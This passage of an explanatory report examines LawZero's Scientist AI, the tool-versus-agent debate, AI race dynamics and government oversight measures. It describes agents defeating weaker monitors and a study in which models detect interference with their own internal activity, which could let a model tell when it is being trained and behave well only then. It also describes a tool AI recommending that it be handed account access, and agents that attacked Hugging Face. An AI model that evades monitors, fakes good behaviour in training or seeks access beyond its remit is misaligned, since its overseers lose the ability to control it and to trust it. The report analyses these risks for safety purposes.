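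Bengio's remarks about using Scientist AI as a guardrail are in tension. He said the guardrail could run on less computing power than the agent because it specialises in predicting harm. But he also criticised existing monitors, arguing that an agent could defeat a monitor less intelligent than itself. A weaker guardrail could still be useful, since it would catch many ordinary mistakes and would not share the agent's reasons for hiding them.

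### What LawZero has built so far

LawZero does not appear to have published results from a trained Scientist AI. Its *Research* page listed no such system in late November 2026, but the page also omitted the July paper, so a prototype could exist without appearing there. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported on 10 November that LawZero planned to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. In July, the chipmaker Nvidia donated computing resources that LawZero (2026) said it would use to train and evaluate core parts of the design.

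The one experimental study on the page tested other developers' models, not Scientist AI. Researchers switched off parts of a model's internal activity, or added random noise to it, while the model read a particular sentence, then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. Models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families could easily identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy, and could learn from examples to distinguish the two kinds of disturbance. Developers have switched off parts of a model's activity during training and sometimes add noise when a model is in use, so a model might be able to detect whether it is being trained. This bears on the risk that a model behaves well only in training.

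Bengio described two experiments to test the new method. In one, LawZero would use it to train a model with fewer than 10 billion adjustable connections from scratch, then compare the model's honesty and ability with those of an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same data. In the other, LawZero would use the method to continue training a larger existing model and check whether deception declined as training went on. The larger model would be closer to something a company could use, but it would lose the mathematical guarantee.

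LawZero found that most of the openly available models it tried did worse on standard benchmarks after a little further training of any kind, probably because their developers had trained them too closely to those tests. A drop in a model's scores after Scientist AI training would therefore not show that the method had made it less capable.

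## Whether users, companies and governments would settle for less agentic AI

Scientist AI is a design that separates prediction from goals. Even if it works as well as Bengio hopes, somebody has to choose it over the agents that companies already sell. People have argued since 2012 about whether anyone would settle for less agentic AI.

### The argument over tools and agents

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the charity evaluator GiveWell, was considering whether to recommend donations to the Singularity Institute, now called MIRI. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, objected that the institute took it for granted that advanced AI would be an agent. His counterexample was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driver to decide. It has no reason to trick anyone into taking a route. He called such systems tools,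 and described the difference as one between two short programs:

| Step | Tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Work out which action would best achieve the aim | Work out which action would best achieve the aim |
| 2 | Explain the result to the user | Carry out the action |

Since only the last step differs, he expected programmers to be able to choose that step. Nearly all software at the time could run as a tool, so he thought a tool should be "our default picture" of AGI too. He also distrusted attempts to prove an agent safe. Even if 100 of the world's most intelligent people had checked the proof, he put the chance of disaster above 90%, because nobody would have tested the theory before everything depended on it. That objection also applies to the safe agent Bengio now wants to build, although Bengio plans to test his method on small models first.

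Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the institute, replied that explaining a plan is an action that affects people. Suppose a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the AI gives whichever answer would get rid of it at the lowest cost. It might tell the patient that death is certain, so that the patient gives up and dies, which also ends the disease. He also pointed out that much software never asks permission. A car adjusts its own fuel mixture, and trading programs place orders within microseconds, because consulting a person would be more trouble than it was worth.

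The essay *Tools want to become agents* adds that when a tool AI looks for the best plan, one unusually useful resource it can recommend is itself. If someone asks how to run an advertising campaign, the AI might tell them to give it access to their accounts.

Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), argued that agents would outcompete tool AIs because they act without waiting for people and because they learn better. An agent can choose what to try next instead of learning only from the data it is given, as a tool does. Suppose an engineer wants to know, to within one degree, at what temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees a glue fails. Testing random temperatures would take about 2,000 attempts on average. Testing the midpoint of the remaining range each time would take 10, because each test halves the range and 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

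For some skills, random data contain almost nothing to learn from. If gripping an object takes ten correct movements in a row and a robot arm has ten options for each, only one random sequence in 10 billion succeeds. An agent can instead start from its best attempt so far and improve on it. Gwern's other example is AlphaGo, which reached professional level by imitating human games but needed to play against itself to surpass people.

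The glue example requires choosing experiments, which Bengio's Predictor could do by calculating how informative each one would be. The robot arm is a harder case for his proposal, because useful data exist only if something has already attempted the task. He plans to use recordings of other agents, which works while companies still build them. If companies stopped, the recordings would have to come from people or narrow robots.

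### How a loop of code turns answers into actions

Suppose a company has a model that only answers questions, and wants it to find a cheaper supplier of paper. A programmer could write code that does the following:

1. Store the goal and a list of available commands, such as searching the web or sending an email.
2. Ask the model which command is most likely to help, given the goal and everything that has happened so far.
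3. Carry out that command.
4. Add the result to the record.
5. Go back to step 2, unless the model answers that the goal has been met.

The model only answers questions, but the whole system pursues a goal. The programmer could turn the system back into Karnofsky's tool by changing step 3 so that the code shows the command to a person.

Waiting for a person to approve commands can slow an agent down considerably. If a job takes 200 commands and the computer needs 10 seconds for each, the agent finishes in 33 minutes without any checks. If a person spends two minutes checking every command, the job takes more than seven hours. If the person checks only the five commands that spend money or contact a stranger, it takes 43 minutes. Requiring approval only for the important steps therefore preserves most of the agent's speed, as long as the code can identify those steps.

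*Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* treats Karnofsky's view as a testable forecast. For a few years the forecast looked reasonable. Language models became knowledgeable about almost everything by learning to predict a fixed body of text, and early chatbots could do little except talk. But programmers soon ran the models in loops, and developers then used reinforcement learning to train them to act. By 2026 the leading companies were all selling agents. Karnofsky was right that a system could have broad intelligence with little agency, but wrong about what companies would do with such a system.

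Bengio's distinction has also become less useful as a safety measure. In Google Maps, step 1 is only a calculation. But a model that developers have rewarded for completing tasks may be somewhat goal-directed in step 1, so removing its ability to act would not remove everything he worries about.

### What users want to hand over

Companies build agents because customers want them and building them makes business sense, according to *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. That is generally true, but users seem to want agents to have less autonomy than companies could give them.

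*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed 289 people in the United States about handing everyday and work tasks to AI. How much they wanted to hand over depended heavily on the task. They wanted more automation if they trusted the AI, had used it for that task before or expected to save money, and less if they feared losing something they found fulfilling. In their written answers, people tended to prefer an AI that did much of the work but let them oversee it, give approval or make the final decision.

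*Assistant or Actor?* (2026) studied 20 university students who used an agent called OpenClaw for five common tasks. They were dissatisfied because the agent did things they would not have authorised, not because it made errors. The study calls this "delegation regret".

Both studies are small, and survey answers may not predict what people buy. The studies suggest there is a market for agents that ask before spending money or sending a message. They do not show demand for AI without goals, because someone who wants to approve a purchase usually still wants the agent to find the product and fill in the form.

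Businesses have a stronger reason to pay for safety. Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, reported that major insurers had balked at covering losses caused by AI. He also cited a forecast that the market for products to manage AI risks would grow to US$21 billion a year by 2035. Bengio expects early versions of Scientist AI to sell first in fields where mistakes have serious consequences, such as banking and the military. But most of these customers would buy it as a guardrail to make an agent usable, so it could lead them to use more agents.

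### What Scientist AI would cost

LawZero had US$30 million when it launched in June 2025 and just over US$35 million after a grant from the Gates Foundation, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*. In February 2026, Canada and Germany signed a declaration that named LawZero's work as a possible area of cooperation, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). In September, the two governments announced funding for LawZero that LawZero (2026) described as "up to" C$300 million, or a little over US$200 million.

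The $300 million in backing from Canada and Germany will pay for an office in Berlin and for computing in Canada, which the data-centre companies Hypertec and 5C will help supply, according to *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026). LawZero had about 40 employees in July and hoped to have 100 within a year. Bengio wrote in October that LawZero had a plan to secure billions more.

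Wiblin said in the 80,000 Hours interview that the leading AI companies are together spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and training. If they spend $200 billion a year, LawZero's whole grant would cover about nine hours of that spending. Bengio thinks hundreds of millions of dollars are enough to demonstrate the method on a small scale. Training a full-sized model from scratch would take billions, and he hopes a successful demonstration will persuade companies or governments to pay for it.

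A company's costs would depend on how it used the design. If it kept its present agent and trained an equally capable Scientist AI to monitor that agent, it would need roughly twice as much computing power, a figure Wiblin suggested and Bengio agreed with. If it replaced its agent with one built on the Predictor, it would need to train only one model, and Bengio does not expect that to cost much more than training an agent does now. The method is so close to present training that the company could also use most of the industry's efficiency improvements.

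Bengio even thinks Scientist AI might be more capable, because it would learn to reason in explicit steps about causes, which stay the same when circumstances change. Wiblin was sceptical, saying that if this were true, companies would already be investing in Scientist AI. Bengio answered that he had not yet published the mathematics, and that companies were too busy competing to survive to pay attention to a different approach. He has since published the mathematics, so only his second reason still applies.

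A leading company that moved a fifth of its staff to Scientist AI could fall behind its competitors if the project failed. Wiblin suggested that a company already behind might be more willing to take that risk, and Bengio found this plausible. LawZero is also considering partnerships with companies such as Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models, that would build LawZero's methods into their own systems.

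Bengio says that most companies would adopt a method that was safe and didn't reduce capability. This is plausible, but nobody has shown that his method meets both conditions. Its guarantee also holds only if developers give up training on outcomes, which Gwern considered the main advantage of agents. The practical question is how much capability companies would give up to avoid the risk.

### The race as a two-player game

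In 2012, Karnofsky responded to the argument that competition would force developers to build agents. He wrote that anyone who released an unsafe agent to gain power would already be ignoring common sense and would not stop to apply a theory of how to give it good goals. He concluded that the remedy was security measures to prevent people from launching such agents. He did not consider a developer that took the danger seriously but thought it had to compete anyway.

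Bengio compares this situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. Suppose that two companies each choose whether to race, by building the most capable agents they can with present methods, or to hold back. The following numbers are invented:

- The companies have 100 points of profit to divide. They get 50 each if they make the same choice, but a company that races alone gets 90.
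- Each company that races adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a disaster.
- A disaster costs each company 200 points.

Each company's payoff is then

payoff = profit − chance of disaster × 200

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets −10, B gets 70 |
| A races | A gets 70, B gets −10 | A gets 10, B gets 10 |

A does better by racing whatever B does. Racing gets A 70 points instead of 50 if B holds back, and 10 instead of −10 if B races. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 10 points each, when they could have had 50 each if both had held back.

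An agreement to hold back would not help if the companies could cheat unnoticed. Racing gains a company 20 points whatever its rival does, so a fine of 60 points would deter it only if the chance of being caught were above one third. Bengio wants more research on how rivals such as the United States and China could verify a treaty. He says many people who have started to think about it believe software or hardware could feasibly be changed to allow verification. In October he recalled that in 1946 the United States offered to place atomic weapons under international control, and that the plan failed within a year because neither side would leave the race first.

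A safe method could change the outcome without any agreement if it put companies at only a small commercial disadvantage. In the example, a company that holds back alone loses 40 of its 50 points of profit to its rival. If Scientist AI were good enough to reduce that loss below 20 points, using it would be the better choice whatever the rival did. The loss from using the method only has to be smaller than the damage the company expects to avoid. This is the best argument for funding LawZero even if no treaty is in sight.

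The choice also depends on how risky the companies believe racing is. If both thought that each racer added 25 percentage points to the chance of disaster, racing alone would be worth 40 points, less than the 50 from holding back together. Holding back would also be better if the other company raced, though both results would be bad. But if only one company believed this, it would stop and the other would keep racing. Liability could have a similar effect, because the 200 points cover only a company's own losses. Making it pay for harm to other people would raise that figure, but no company can pay more than it is worth.

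Real companies can respond to one another over time, and they sometimes hold back on their own. OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face attack. In September it decided to scrap a model called Astra 6.1. Jasper Jackson wrote in the publication Transformer that this was a good decision but should not have been OpenAI's to make. But a company can give up one model more easily than a whole way of building models.

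### Why Anthropic builds what it considers dangerous

Anthropic's main reason for taking part is that others would do so anyway. As Wiblin paraphrased its view, what Anthropic expects to do should probably be illegal, but if it stopped, other people would do the same thing more dangerously. Bengio agreed that competition makes risky behaviour rational for a single company in this way.

Anthropic is in effect denying that its own participation makes a disaster more likely. Suppose that its rivals alone would create a 20% chance of disaster, and that Anthropic's safety methods would reduce this to 17%. Taking part would be right even for a company that didn't care about profit. But if the extra competition made everyone hurry and raised the chance to 23%, it would be better for Anthropic to leave. Nobody has measured either effect, and a company that earns money from AI has a financial reason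 to believe that its participation reduces the risk.

In 2023 Anthropic adopted a policy of pausing if its safety measures could not keep up with its models. In February 2026, a month after Amodei had called stopping untenable, it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. In the payoff example, holding back alone is the worst result for a company. But a commitment that depends on what competitors do offers little protection in a race, when it would be most needed.

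In November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the statement accuses the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cite the dropped commitments. The center's *AISN #86* (2026) reports more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signers included both safety researchers and people who want AI to advance faster, so they probably agree that Anthropic is inconsistent but not on what it should do.

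In his October letter, Bengio rejects the argument that the United States must reach self-improving AI before China, as well as each American company's claim that only it would use the technology morally. He says neither country nor any of the companies is ready to build such systems safely. If he is right, it matters much less who builds them first. His argument is a good reply to people who want to win the race, but it does not fully answer those who think the race will happen regardless and hope to make it slightly safer.

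Bengio also quotes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September and described an atmosphere of "almost resignation" among people who expected the race to continue whatever they did. Bengio urges safety-minded researchers to leave, though he admits that they have more information and resources inside the companies. Their departure could slow the companies, but it could also leave the work to people less concerned about safety.

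### How far governments have gone

Bengio briefed the UN Security Council on the year's incidents shortly before he wrote the letter. He reports that Altman and Amodei gave speeches very similar to his own, and that Altman said, "We have a choice in front of us." Bengio thinks the companies' behaviour shows that their leaders do not really believe this.

The strongest demand came from the public rather than from governments. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which Bengio and Hinton signed. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The statement has no legal force. It would restrict AI's capability rather than its autonomy, so a company could comply and still sell agents that do a week's work without supervision.

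In September 2026 the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks included this.

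On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Burnham has indicated that these principles should come before a British law on AI, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

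| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Would it limit what agents may do alone? |
|---|---|---|
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Public appeal | Not directly, since it would limit capability |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Announced | No, it only provides for discussion |
| People involved in military decisions | Described by Bessent, but not in writing | Yes, within the armed forces, if the countries put it into practice |
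| AI "always under human control" | Declared by China | Not without rules that say what control requires |
| Manchester Compact | Proposed by Britain | Possibly, depending on what it requires as oversight |

"Human control" could mean that a person approves each important action, or only that somebody can switch the agent off. OpenAI had only the second kind of control over the agents that attacked Hugging Face. A rule limiting autonomy would have to be more specific, for example by forbidding an agent to spend money, copy itself or enter another organisation's computers without a person's approval. That would be close to what users in the surveys said they wanted.

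Bengio would like a group of countries, probably democracies at first, to develop advanced AI together. They would promise to build it safely, share the benefits and not use it to dominate others. Wiblin worried that such a group might oppress the rest of the world, or that one member might seize control of it. Bengio replied that having about ten governments would make this harder, and that their treaty would have to set out their commitments clearly. Canada and Germany's support for LawZero is a small step in this direction, but it funds an alternative to today's agents without restricting them.

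Any treaty limiting AI autonomy would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count chips and estimate how much computing power a company uses, which is why Aguirre, Yudkowsky and Soares all propose controls on computing. But a programmer can turn a tool into an agent by changing one step in a loop, without changing the model or the chips. To check that the model was still being used only as a tool, inspectors would need to see the code around it and reliable records of what it did.
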